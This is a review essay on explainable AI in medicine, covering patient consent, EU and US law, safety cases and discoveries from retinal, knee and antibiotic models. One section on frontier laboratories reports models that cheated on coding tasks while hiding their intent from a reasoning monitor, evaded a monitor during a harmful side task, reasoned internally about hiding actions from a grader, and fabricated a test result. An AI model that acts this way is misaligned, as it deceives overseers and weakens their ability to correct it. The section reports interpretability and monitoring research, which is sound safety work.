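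The consent argument remains common. Martinho, Sobreiro and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Responsibility in Medical AI*, repeat that a system which recommends a therapy without an intelligible explanation limits both the patient's consent and the doctor's ability to justify the decision. They also sorted 187 papers on the ethics of medical AI by main theme. Transparency and explainability was the most common, at 34.8%, while patient autonomy accounted for 8.6%. The classification relied on keywords in titles and abstracts, so it is a rough guide, but it suggests that researchers discuss transparency far more often than the patients' rights that are supposed to justify it. Giorgetti, Contissa and Basile (2025), in *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship*, ask whether, and how far, explainability is worth seeking.

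### Information about a system and explanation of an output

Much of what people call transparency is information about a system, such as its purpose, training data, test performance and known limits. This information is the same for every patient. An explanation of an output concerns one case, such as why a particular image received its score, and either kind of information can be useful without the other.

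Suppose breast-screening software detects 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 5% of women without cancer, and 1% of the women screened have cancer. Out of 10,000 women, the software flags 90 of the 100 with cancer and 495 of the 9,900 without it. A woman with a flagged mammogram therefore has a 90 in 585 chance of having cancer, or about 15%. She needs that number to decide what to do next, and a heatmap of her mammogram doesn't provide it.

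An explanation of her own result could give a patient information that the test figures don't contain. If the radiologist says that the software reacted to a distortion in the upper part of her left breast, she might answer that a surgeon removed a harmless lump there six years ago. Scar tissue can look like cancer on a mammogram, so she now has grounds to question the score.

People in different roles need different mixtures of the two:

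- **A radiologist** needs to know beforehand which scanners and patients the developer tested the system on. During a reading, she needs a reason that she can check against the film. Räz, Pahud De Mortanges and Reyes (2025), in *Explainable AI in medicine*, describe an imaginary stroke patient to show how much the setting matters. In the emergency room a short phrase may be enough, because a longer explanation would delay treatment. The staff who plan his recovery can use a fuller one.
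- **A patient** needs to know that software played a part, what it was for and how often it is wrong. She also needs the main reasons for her own result, usually in the clinician's words.
- **A hospital buyer** needs test results from patients and machines like the hospital's own. Explanations of some sample cases can help its specialists check that the system's behaviour makes medical sense.
- **A regulator** needs documents on the data, the tests and later changes to the software. One patient's heatmap is of little use to a regulator, except in an investigation of what went wrong in that case.

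*XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI* (Krutský, Němeček and colleagues) similarly assigns each role a main purpose, and the person subject to a decision wants to know how to change it. That purpose fits a rejected loan applicant, who can pay off a debt, better than a patient, who cannot change the nodule on her scan. A patient has more use for reasons she can compare with her own medical history. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (Arbelaez Ossa, Starke and colleagues, 2022) responds to these differences by proposing minimum standards of explainability that serve the main groups in healthcare.

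### The right to an explanation in EU data protection law

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a person subject to an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does.

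A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, identified in the judgment as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. When CK asked for the reasons, the firm sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the firm had not explained enough. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that ruling, refused to act because it thought the firm had already met its obligation.

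CK went back to court. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that she should receive the mathematical formula, the value she had been given for each factor, and a list of scores that the same formula had produced over a year. The CJEU held instead that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. The firm could not provide this by giving her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible. It also could not use the complexity of its system as an excuse.

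The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed with different personal data. This is a counterfactual explanation, like the one Buchholz's bank gives its applicant. If a firm objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not simply exclude trade secrets from the right of access.

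The CJEU's reasoning closely resembles the ethical argument. The GDPR lets people contest certain automated decisions, and the court held that this right could not fully serve its purpose unless they first understood the reasons for those decisions.

The ruling applies to only part of medicine, because this right concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing". It does not cover a diagnosis that a radiologist makes herself after studying the film and considering the software's score. Whether it applies is less clear when people merely approve what the software recommends. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that the court's 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment treated a credit score as an automated decision where another company "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning might apply to a hospital whose staff follow a triage score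 almost automatically, but *SCHUFA* was about credit. The GDPR also restricts purely automated decisions based on health data, generally requiring explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

### The AI Act and medical devices

The EU AI Act sets further requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 13, the company that makes such a system must design it so that the organisations using it, called deployers, can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The company must also supply clear and complete instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, any features that help explain its output.

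Most of this is information about the system. The article does not prescribe heatmaps or any other method. Krutský and colleagues note that experts dispute whether the Act requires explainable AI methods at all. A maker could plausibly argue that a well-documented score with a good manual is enough.

*Article 86* gives people who suffer a significant adverse effect from a decision the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this one also covers decisions that a human made on the basis of a system's output, which is how most medical AI is used. But it applies only to systems in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III, apart from critical infrastructure. Annex III includes software that sorts patients in an emergency and systems that public bodies use to decide who is eligible for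 healthcare, but not diagnostic imaging as such. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, adds that the Article 86 right matters only where a person has no right to an explanation under the GDPR.

AI medical devices become high-risk by another route. The Act covers products that need an outside assessment under existing EU safety laws, including the medical device regulations. During negotiations over the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amends the AI Act, it was uncertain whether medical devices would remain in this category. The law firm Taylor Wessing confirms in *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* that they did. The *AI Digital Health Newsletter* from MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, also reports that manufacturers must meet both the AI Act and the medical device regulations.

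The date for these products moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows. Annex III systems have an earlier date, 2 December 2027. For software that reads scans, the position is now as follows:

| Rule | Who receives the information | Does it cover scan-reading software? | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The patient | Only if the decision counts as automated | 2018 |
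| AI Act, Article 13 | The hospital | Yes, if the software is a high-risk medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The patient | Only if it also has an Annex III use | 2 August 2026, but see below |

Article 86 kept the Act's general start date, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the provisions that classify a system as high-risk, including those for Annex III. Patients may therefore find the right to an explanation difficult to use until December 2027.

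A model already on the market by the 2028 date escapes the new duties until its maker significantly changes the design, and the maker can keep selling new units of it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Omnibus also requires the European Commission to specify by August 2027 where device makers can skip certain duties because the device laws already provide equal protection. The duties it may limit include Article 13. In December 2025 the Commission separately proposed changes to the device laws, which might free medical devices from the high-risk requirements, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* (2026).

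Until the new duties begin, the medical device regulations are the main product rules for these devices. Amann and colleagues observed in 2020 that the main regulation does not specifically require explainability.

### Reviewing the basis of a recommendation in the United States

In June 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator published guiding principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. They define transparency as clear communication of a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. They ask makers to consider everyone involved, including patients, and to provide information at the point where people need it. The principles are not binding, and the words "when available" allow a maker not to explain how the device reached an output.

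American law has a firmer requirement for some other software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts certain decision-support programs from regulation as medical devices. To qualify, a program must, among other things, let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. The FDA's 2022 guidance suggested that developers could do this partly by describing the program's logic, the data behind it and its test results in plain language. The program should also show the relevant facts about the patient.

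In January 2026 the FDA revised this guidance to say that it would not enforce the device rules against some programs that give a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. The revision could not remove the requirement that professionals be able to review the basis of a recommendation, because that requirement is in the statute.

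Software that analyses medical images cannot use this exemption, however well it explains its outputs, because the same law excludes it. An app that recommends a drug from a patient's blood results and a published guideline may avoid device regulation if a doctor can follow its reasoning, but a network that reads chest X-rays is still a device even if it provides a heatmap. The exemption therefore does not require imaging software to let clinicians review the basis of its recommendations, and software that does so is still regulated.

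### What makers disclose

Public documents on imaging products often lack basic information about the system. Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024), in *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, examined 14 radiology products that carried the CE mark, which a product needs for sale in the EU. All were in risk class IIb, the second highest for medical devices. The researchers searched makers' websites, scientific papers and a European database for answers to 55 questions about each product, giving one point for a full answer and half a point for a partial one. The products scored between 6.4% and 60.9% of the possible points, with a median of 29.1%. Information was especially scarce on training data, ethical considerations and limits on use.

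Transparency looks no better in the United States. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored the public summaries of 1,012 devices, not all of them for imaging, on 17 items. The average score was 3.3. More than half of the summaries reported no measure of performance.

Both audits covered only public information. Regulators see confidential files, and a hospital can ask for more information before it signs a contract. Patients usually can do neither, so the gaps in public information matter most to them. The gaps also weaken the assumption that information about the system is easy to provide and already available, leaving only individual outputs to explain.

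### Disclosure that nobody understands

Critics can object that more disclosure would not fix this. A maker could answer all 55 questions in a manual that no radiologist opens, and a hospital could add a paragraph about AI to a consent form that patients sign without reading. In CK's case, Dun & Bradstreet had given her information that a public authority accepted as sufficient, although it implied the opposite of the decision against her.

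Defenders reply that such a disclosure fails by their own standard. Räz and colleagues require an explanation to be both accurate and understandable, so even accurate and relevant information fails to explain if people cannot grasp it. The CJEU applied a similar standard when it rejected the bare formula. A hospital could test for understanding by asking patients to describe in their own words what the software did and what they could say against its result, and it could rewrite the explanation if they were unable to. Defenders can add that many patients sign surgical consent forms without reading them, yet few people conclude that surgeons should stop asking for consent.

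This reply works well for information about a system, which a hospital can simplify and check, but less well for explanations of single outputs. Räz and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between accuracy and ease of understanding, and a simple, convincing heatmap could satisfy a patient while misrepresenting what the network did. The CJEU's standard refers to the procedure "actually applied", so an explanation that misrepresents the model does not meet the duty, even if everyone understands it.

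## The case for explanations as a safety measure

An explanation prevents harm only if someone acts on it, though a patient may have a right to one regardless. Advocates describe two ways to use explanations for safety. A clinician treating a patient could see that the model relied on the wrong part of the image and override it. A developer could use explanations, before and after release, as evidence that the system fails rarely and in known ways.

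### The clinician's override

Suppose a model reports a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray, and its heatmap highlights a chest drain. Doctors insert these tubes to treat collapsed lungs, so a model can learn to use the drain as a sign of the condition. A radiologist who saw this would check whether the lung had already reinflated. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023), a review, argues more generally that explanations let experts judge whether a decision was reasonable, so they can detect a problem early and step in.

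For an override to correct an error, four conditions must hold:

1. The explanation is faithful, so it shows what actually produced the wrong output.
2. It looks different from the explanation of a correct output.
3. The clinician notices the difference.
4. The clinician acts rightly, by rejecting the output and reaching the correct conclusion.

If a model mistakes an old scar for a tumour, a faithful heatmap will highlight the scar, just as it would have highlighted a tumour. The heatmap gives the radiologist no warning, because the model used the right part of the image but misclassified it.

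Write $F$, $D$, $N$ and $A$ for the four conditions, in order. The share of errors that the clinician catches through the explanation is

$$P(\text{caught})=P(F)\,P(D\mid F)\,P(N\mid F,D)\,P(A\mid F,D,N).$$

Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. With the invented rates 0.8, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the product is 0.216, so the clinician catches about 22% of the model's errors. A perfectly faithful method would raise this only to 27%. Explanations that make errors look different would help more, since raising the second rate from 0.5 to 0.8 would bring the total to about 35%.

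Even 22% may overstate the explanation's benefit. A radiologist also reads the film herself, and if she would have caught half of those errors anyway, the explanation prevents only 11%. But the formula also leaves out cases where an unfaithful heatmap happens to make her suspicious of a wrong answer, which would raise the figure.

It also leaves out false alarms. Suppose the model reads 1,000 films and gets 100 wrong. The explanations help the radiologist correct about 22 of them. But if odd-looking heatmaps also lead her to reject 5% of the 900 correct outputs, she adds 45 new errors and the patients are worse off. In general, if the model's error rate is $e$, the share of errors caught is $c$ and the share of correct outputs wrongly rejected is $w$, explanations reduce the number of errors only if

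$$w<\frac{e}{1-e}\,c.$$

Here the limit is 2.4%. It falls to about 0.4% for a model that is wrong on only 2% of films, so fewer false alarms are acceptable when the model is more accurate. This calculation counts every error equally. A hospital could reasonably accept more false alarms if each one required only a second look and each error caught was a cancer the model had missed.

An explanation also cannot supply everything a clinician needs to override the software. Zhang and colleagues adopt four conditions for human oversight from Sterz and others: the overseer needs enough knowledge of the decision, the power to change the outcome, self-control and suitable intentions. A heatmap can help only with the knowledge. If a hospital demands a written justification for every override but none for agreeing with the software, a tired radiologist may let a suspicious result stand. Zhang and colleagues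 also report that researchers have ways to test faithfulness but no precise definition of an understandable or effective explanation. Realistic values for the last two rates have to come from trials with clinicians.

### What a safety case contains

The developer's route does not depend on a clinician noticing an error in time. Its main tool is the safety case, a documented, structured and evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers have long written safety cases for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual structure, in which arguments link claims to evidence. For example, if the claim is that a vehicle's brakes will work and the evidence is a test report, the argument must give the reason why passing that test supports the claim.

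Traditional safety cases check a system against a specification. For example, an engineer can test whether an infusion pump ever exceeds its specified maximum dose. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) points out that machine learning systems often have no clear specification. Its example is a system that advises when to take an intensive-care patient off mechanical ventilation. Doctors who remove the breathing tube too early may have to put it back, and leaving it in too long risks infection. Nobody can write a complete rule for the right moment, which is one reason to use machine learning.

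Explanations can partly fill this gap. If they reveal what the model has learned, doctors can review it as they would have reviewed a written rule. The review *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* singles out two methods from work on the ventilation problem: feature importance, which ranks the inputs by their influence, and counterfactual examples. A much simplified safety case for such a system might look like this:

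| Claim | Evidence from explanations | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model relies on medically sensible signs | Feature rankings over many patients, reviewed by intensive-care doctors | Checks of the training data |
| Trivial changes do not reverse its advice | Counterfactual examples showing the smallest change that does | Tests with slightly altered inputs |
| Doctors can recognise bad advice | The reasons displayed with each recommendation | Trials with doctors |
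| Harmful advice is rare | None directly | Results on new patients at other hospitals |

The third claim relies on the bedside route, so all of that route's conditions apply to the safety case too. Patients care most about the fourth claim, which explanations can support only indirectly. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* concludes that explanations have a valuable role in a safety case but are not sufficient on their own.

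### Failures too rare to test for

The best argument for including explanations is that testing has difficulty with rare failures. Suppose a developer tests a system on $n$ independent cases and sees no dangerous failure. The highest failure rate $p$ that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The developer needs about 30,000 cases without a dangerous failure to show that such failures occur in fewer than one case in 10,000. If one patient in 1,000 has an unusual implant, those 30,000 cases include only about 30 such patients. Even if none of those 30 cases fails, the failure rate in that group could still be nearly 10%.

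*Explainable AI* (2026) argues that inspecting a model's internal representations matters especially for rare events with severe consequences, such as mechanical failures, where small early signs may have a disproportionate influence on safety. In medical imaging, an explanation might show that the model treats an implant as a sign of disease, and the developer could then collect more images of patients with implants. A handful of cases may be enough to suggest this problem, but they are far too few to measure how often the model fails.

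Explanations are more useful for identifying hazards than for showing that none have been missed. A developer can find a fault from one explanation that is accurate but partial, but ruling out serious faults requires explanations that omit nothing important. Markus and colleagues call this property completeness and distinguish it from soundness. For example, even if a thousand heatmaps highlight lung opacities, the model might still rely on an implant in the next patient's image.

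### Standards and monitoring

Some safety standards already require software to be open to inspection. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) cites ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, which requires accessible software components in safety-critical systems. A draft on automated driving, ISO/TR 4804, explicitly required explainability for machine learning components.

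The National Health Service in England has two clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for the makers of health software and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. Both require a safety case and a hazard log, which records each known hazard and what has been done about it. Neither defines explainability. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025), a proposal by a nurse and independent researcher, would add explanations to these documents at five points. Rankings of influential features would go into the hazard log during design, and explanations of single cases would help verify the model. Clinicians would then review whether they could use the explanations, and a summary of the findings would go into the safety case. After release, the maker would monitor the explanations for changes.

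Gigiu argues that the standards suit AI poorly because the same input can produce different outputs. This is true of many chatbots, but a trained image classifier normally returns the same score for the same film. The standards fit such a classifier poorly because nobody specified in advance what the score should be. The proposal's worked example is a simulated sepsis warning system, so it shows how to fill in the documents but is no evidence that doing so prevents harm.

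Monitoring after release is the most interesting of the five points, because explanations don't require a confirmed diagnosis. Suppose a hospital starts printing a new tag in the corner of its films, and the share of the model's attribution that falls in the corners rises from 2% to 15% within a week. The maker could investigate months before it had enough confirmed diagnoses to measure a fall in accuracy. But a program that only compared new films with old ones would probably detect the tag too. The explanation adds a reason to think the tag affects the model's output.

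Lee and colleagues list "mechanistic" evidence, about a system's internal workings, among the kinds a safety case can use. But they argue that nobody can yet interpret the internal mechanisms of large neural networks in causal terms, so arguments that depend on understanding each component do not fully apply to these networks. If an organisation builds its product on another company's language model, the supplier may also update the model without notice, leaving the organisation with evidence about a version it no longer uses.

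### The same goal at frontier AI laboratories

Developers of the most capable general models also want to use explanations to prevent harm, mainly from models that behave dangerously or dishonestly. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the goal to an MRI scan for AI and hoped that interpretability would reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. Ordinary tests can miss such problems because a language model, unlike a radiology model, may recognise a test and behave better than it would in use.

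Developers inspect both the reasoning a model writes before its answer and the activity inside the network. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to check another's written reasoning for signs of cheating on programming tasks. This monitor caught far more cheating than one given only actions and answers. But when they also penalised suspicious reasoning during training, the monitored model learned to cheat without writing down its intention.

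A more recent result gives a rough idea of how much it helps to monitor a model's reasoning. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one language model, testers told Mythos 5.1 to carry out a harmful side task without arousing a monitor's suspicion. It succeeded about 25% of the time when the monitor could not see its reasoning and 16–17% when the monitor could. The model wrote very little reasoning even at maximum effort, and its success hardly changed when the testers turned extended reasoning off, so it had little need to write down a plan that a monitor could read. Even when a model does write out its reasoning, that reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

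Inspecting the network's internal activity has revealed things that the written reasoning left out. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that Anthropic's tools found features related to concealment and strategic manipulation in Claude Mythos Preview. In one training episode, the tools indicated that the model was reasoning about how to hide actions from the program grading the task, but none of this reasoning appeared in its scratchpad. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that internal analyses of a later model, Mythos 5, indicated that it represented its own reckless actions as transgressive, and that its written reasoning was harder to interpret than that of earlier models.

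Anthropic examined the model Mythos 5.1 with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates a network's internal activity into sentences. The tool is trained to write sentences that another network can use to reconstruct the original activity. In one coding session, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the new version "wins decisively" in its runs, although the model had no way to run the game. The tool described that passage as a "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary". The model also behaved well in a long simulated conversation with an emotionally dependent user. Nobody had mentioned grading, but the tool described the conversation as a graded exercise.

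Anthropic judged that none of these findings indicated a significant misalignment concern. Most of the transcripts came from an early version of the model, and the company's behaviour monitoring had already flagged them. The tool therefore helped diagnose known suspicious cases, and its results are weak evidence of how well it would find unsuspected ones. In the same document, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", which it attributed to its models' actions in incidents during cybersecurity tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card for the next model, tentatively agrees that the risk remains low but complains that such ratings rest on "vibes".

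Some interpretability researchers have lowered their expectations. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A simple linear classifier trained directly on the network's activity did better, especially on requests unlike those in its training data, and the team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Neel Nanda, who led the team, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that neither interpretability nor tests of behaviour would make developers highly confident that a very capable model was safe. He still thought interpretability was worth pursuing as one of several defences, because a deceptive model would have to get past all of them.

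## The case for explanations as a source of scientific knowledge

An auditor checks a heatmap against what doctors already know. That is impossible when a model predicts something that no doctor can. Some researchers find these models the most interesting to explain, because they may rely on a pattern that doctors have missed, and an explanation might help people describe it.

### What a surprising prediction shows

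Several neural networks can predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, although eye doctors cannot. If a network is right far more often than chance on patients who were not in its training data, the photographs must contain information about sex, even if nobody can say what it is.

A new medical marker has to meet a higher standard. Write $Y$ for the outcome, $X$ for the image and $M$ for what doctors already measure, such as age and blood pressure. The image adds something only if

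$$P(Y\mid X,M)\neq P(Y\mid M).$$

A network might predict heart attacks from a photograph merely by estimating the patient's age, which the doctor could learn by asking. Even when an image adds information, that information may come from a shortcut.

Advocates therefore propose a procedure with five steps:

1. Train a model to predict an outcome that experts cannot read from the same data.
2. Show that it improves on existing markers in new patients.
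3. Use an explanation method to find what the model responds to.
4. State a hypothesis that people can check without the model, such as "men have longer retinal blood vessels".
5. Test the hypothesis on new data or in the laboratory.

Mengaldo (2024) describes the scientific method as a search for rules that describe a phenomenon reproducibly and can be validated by experiments. A prediction alone is not such a rule, which is why the fourth step matters. The fifth matters because doctors have often believed convincing mechanisms that turned out to be false. The review *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* gives the example of radical mastectomy. Surgeons long preferred this operation because they thought removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed otherwise.

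### Sex and heart risk in the retina

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues at Google (2017) trained networks on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*. They tested the networks on 12,026 people from UK Biobank, a British research collection, and 999 patients of an American diabetes screening service. The AUC for predicting sex was 0.97 in both groups. The networks estimated the British participants' ages with an average error of 3.26 years, compared with 7.06 years for guessing the average age every time.

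The researchers then made heatmaps and showed three ophthalmologists 100 of them for each prediction, without revealing what the network was predicting. The doctors judged that 95% of the maps for age highlighted blood vessels, and 78% of those for sex highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. But the maps came from smaller, less powerful networks that the researchers trained separately, so they don't show how the best networks worked. The maps for sex also gave only a location, not what differs there between men and women.

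Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, noted that nobody had replicated the result for sex. Two groups did so the following year, with lower scores. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, also used UK Biobank and reached an AUC of 0.93. Their model's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on outside data, according to *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, used 135,667 photographs from a varied group of patients and reached an AUC of 0.80.

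The explanations agreed less well than the predictions did. Munk and colleagues' analysis pointed to the optic disc, as Poplin's had, but Korot and colleagues' analysis pointed to the fovea, the part of the retina responsible for the sharpest vision.

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues followed the procedure through to a test on people. They trained a network to recognise sex, studied visualisations of what it responded to, and wrote down 14 hypotheses about how men's and women's retinas differ. Nine held up on a second dataset, and five of those also held up on a third. In men, the blood vessels were longer, had more branches and branching points, and covered more of one quarter of the retina, while the area around the optic disc was darker.

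Testing each hypothesis twice greatly reduces the risk that a false one passes by chance. If all 14 hypotheses were false and each had a 5% chance of passing each test, the expected number to pass both would be $14\times0.05^2=0.035$.

Finally, the researchers taught 26 ophthalmologists to look for the new features. Before the training, they did no better than chance or than a group of 31 non-experts. Afterwards, their performance improved by 2.63 standard deviations, a very large effect. The network had shown only that a difference existed. The researchers found candidate features in the visualisations, then tested them on later datasets, where most failed and five held.

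At least one of the five has independent support. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports that women's retinas are brighter in green and blue, which fits the darker area in men. The researchers measured colour, optic disc shape and blood vessel position directly, and a simple statistical model based on such measurements reached an AUC of 0.78 in young adults. This suggests that researchers could have made the finding without a deep network.

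Doctors don't need a retinal photograph to learn a patient's sex, so predicting sex from one is mainly a trial of the method, but it may also be useful for studying disease. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* trained a network to predict sex from retinal images of patients with diabetic retinopathy. The network did well despite having few training images, and the researchers suggest that the disease may look different in men and women.

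Predicting heart risk would be far more useful, but the evidence of a discovery there is weaker. Poplin and colleagues trained another network to predict serious heart events within five years. Its AUC was 0.70, close to the 0.72 of SCORE, a European risk calculator that uses a cholesterol test. A photograph that does nearly as well could help when no blood test is available. But combining the network with SCORE also gave 0.72, so the photograph added no measurable improvement. Only 105 people in the test group had an event, too few to rule out a small gain. Age alone gave 0.66, and the network may partly have been estimating age.

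The review *Artificial intelligence in fundus photography for type 2 diabetes* notes that later heatmaps for heart risk and high blood pressure have also highlighted blood vessels. This makes biological sense, but the review adds that several studies never checked whether the highlighted regions contained real damage.

### Eyeliner and low haemoglobin

For the Google framework, which uses counterfactual images, Lang, Cole-Lewis and their colleagues trained an image generator alongside each classifier they wanted to explain. The generator represents a picture as a long list of numbers, some of which each control a single visible trait. The researchers changed one number at a time, measured the effect on the classifier's estimate, and looked for traits that moved the estimate by more than 15 percentage points in many images. Doctors, engineers and social scientists then studied pairs of pictures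 with more and less of each trait, and suggested what the trait was and why it might matter.

The researchers tried this on eight tasks. Some provided a useful check on the method because the generator reproduced signs that doctors already knew, such as the spoke-shaped clouding of a cataract or the wider retinal veins of smokers.

Other traits were less expected. One classifier used photographs of the outside of the eye to estimate whether a patient had low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia, with an AUC of 0.79. Adding eyeliner raised its estimate of the likelihood of low haemoglobin. Because low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, the panel suspected that the classifier was using make-up as a clue to sex and age.

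A classifier for poorly controlled diabetes gave lower estimates to people with a thicker pale ring around the cornea. Both the ring and high blood sugar become more common with age, so the panel had expected the opposite. It suspected that the screening programme that supplied the photographs had referred its sickest patients elsewhere, leaving unusually healthy older people. The classifier also responded to pale eyelid margins. These might be an early sign of a gland disease that is more common in diabetics, which would be a real medical finding, or the effect of make-up or medication.

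For sex, the generator showed the blood vessels behind the retina more clearly in men, whereas earlier research had found the reverse. The panel suggested that short-sightedness or pigmentation might differ between the men and women in the dataset. Lang and Cole-Lewis do not claim to have shown what causes any of these associations, and left the new hypotheses to be tested in later studies. The images made it possible to ask which associations came from disease and which from make-up or referral practices, a question that could not have been answered from the classifiers' scores.

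### Knee pain that the standard grade misses

In the United States, Black patients with knee osteoarthritis report more pain than other patients whose X-rays have the same severity grade. The cause might be something outside the knee, such as stress, or the knees might have damage that the standard grading scale does not capture. Doctors developed that scale decades ago in white British populations.

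In 2021, American researchers tested the second possibility by training a network on 25,049 X-rays to predict the pain that patients reported rather than the grade a radiologist gave. They tested it on 11,320 X-rays from 1,295 other patients. Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse on average. Adjusting for the standard grade reduced the gap by 9%, to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's score reduced it by 43%, to 6.1 points.

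The network also predicted pain better than the standard grade among patients of the same race, which suggests it was not simply recognising a patient's race and predicting more pain. Networks trained on more diverse data reduced the gap by an average of 4.9 times as much as the standard grade did, compared with 2.3 times for a network trained on an equally large set with no Black patients. All these networks leave most of the variation in pain between knees unexplained. The main one accounted for 16% of it, compared with 10% for the standard grade.

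Explanation contributed almost nothing to this result. The researchers published a sample heatmap but could not determine which features of the knee the network was using. Prediction was enough to change the debate about pain, but a surgeon needs to know what the damage is before deciding whether an operation can repair it. If doctors used the network's score in place of the standard grade, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for replacement would rise from 11% to 22%. Only a trial could show whether surgery would relieve those patients' pain. All the patients came from a single research project, and the researchers called for tests in other populations.

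### A class of antibiotics

Laboratories can test a hypothesis about a chemical much faster than hospitals can test one about a disease. In a study published in December 2023, Wong, Collins and colleagues at MIT measured which of 39,312 compounds stopped the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* from growing and which harmed human cells. They used the results to train graph neural networks, which represent a molecule as atoms joined by bonds, and then used the networks to score about 12 million other compounds.

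For each of the most promising compounds, an algorithm searched for a small part of the molecule that the networks would still score highly on its own. Compounds that shared such a part formed a possible new class of antibiotic. The researchers tested 283 compounds, and the ones that killed the bacteria were more common in these classes. One class worked against MRSA, a drug-resistant form of the bacterium, and reduced infections in mice.

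The networks' scores alone would have given the chemists a list of compounds to buy and test. The explanation added a claim about structure, which chemists could test on other molecules with the same part and use to design new ones. Experiments then showed that one class of compounds had the predicted effect in living animals. These experiments are good evidence for the hypothesis, but they were part of the same study, so they don't confirm it independently. Also, many drugs that work in mice fail in people.

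### Reading the features of biological models

More recently, researchers have looked for discoveries inside foundation models, which are large models trained on broad collections of data and adaptable to many tasks. In biology, the data may be DNA, proteins or records of which genes are active in millions of cells. Researchers apply sparse autoencoders to these models and try to match each resulting feature to something biological.

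The most informative test so far had a largely negative result. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) examined Geneformer and scGPT, two models of gene activity in single cells. In Geneformer, 52% of 82,525 features matched known groups of genes, such as those involved in cell division, as did 31% of 24,527 features in scGPT. Switching off a feature in Geneformer usually affected the model's predictions for the matching genes more than for others, with a median ratio of 2.36 across 50 features, so the labels described something the model used.

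Kendiukhov then compared the features with laboratory experiments that silenced genes one at a time. Some genes produce transcription factors, proteins that control the activity of other genes. If the model had learned which genes each factor controls, silencing the factor should have changed the features for those genes in particular. This happened for only three of 48 factors, and for five after Kendiukhov trained the autoencoder on cells from several tissues. The models seem to have learned which genes tend to be active together but little about which genes control which, so a better explanation method probably couldn't extract much more about gene control from them.

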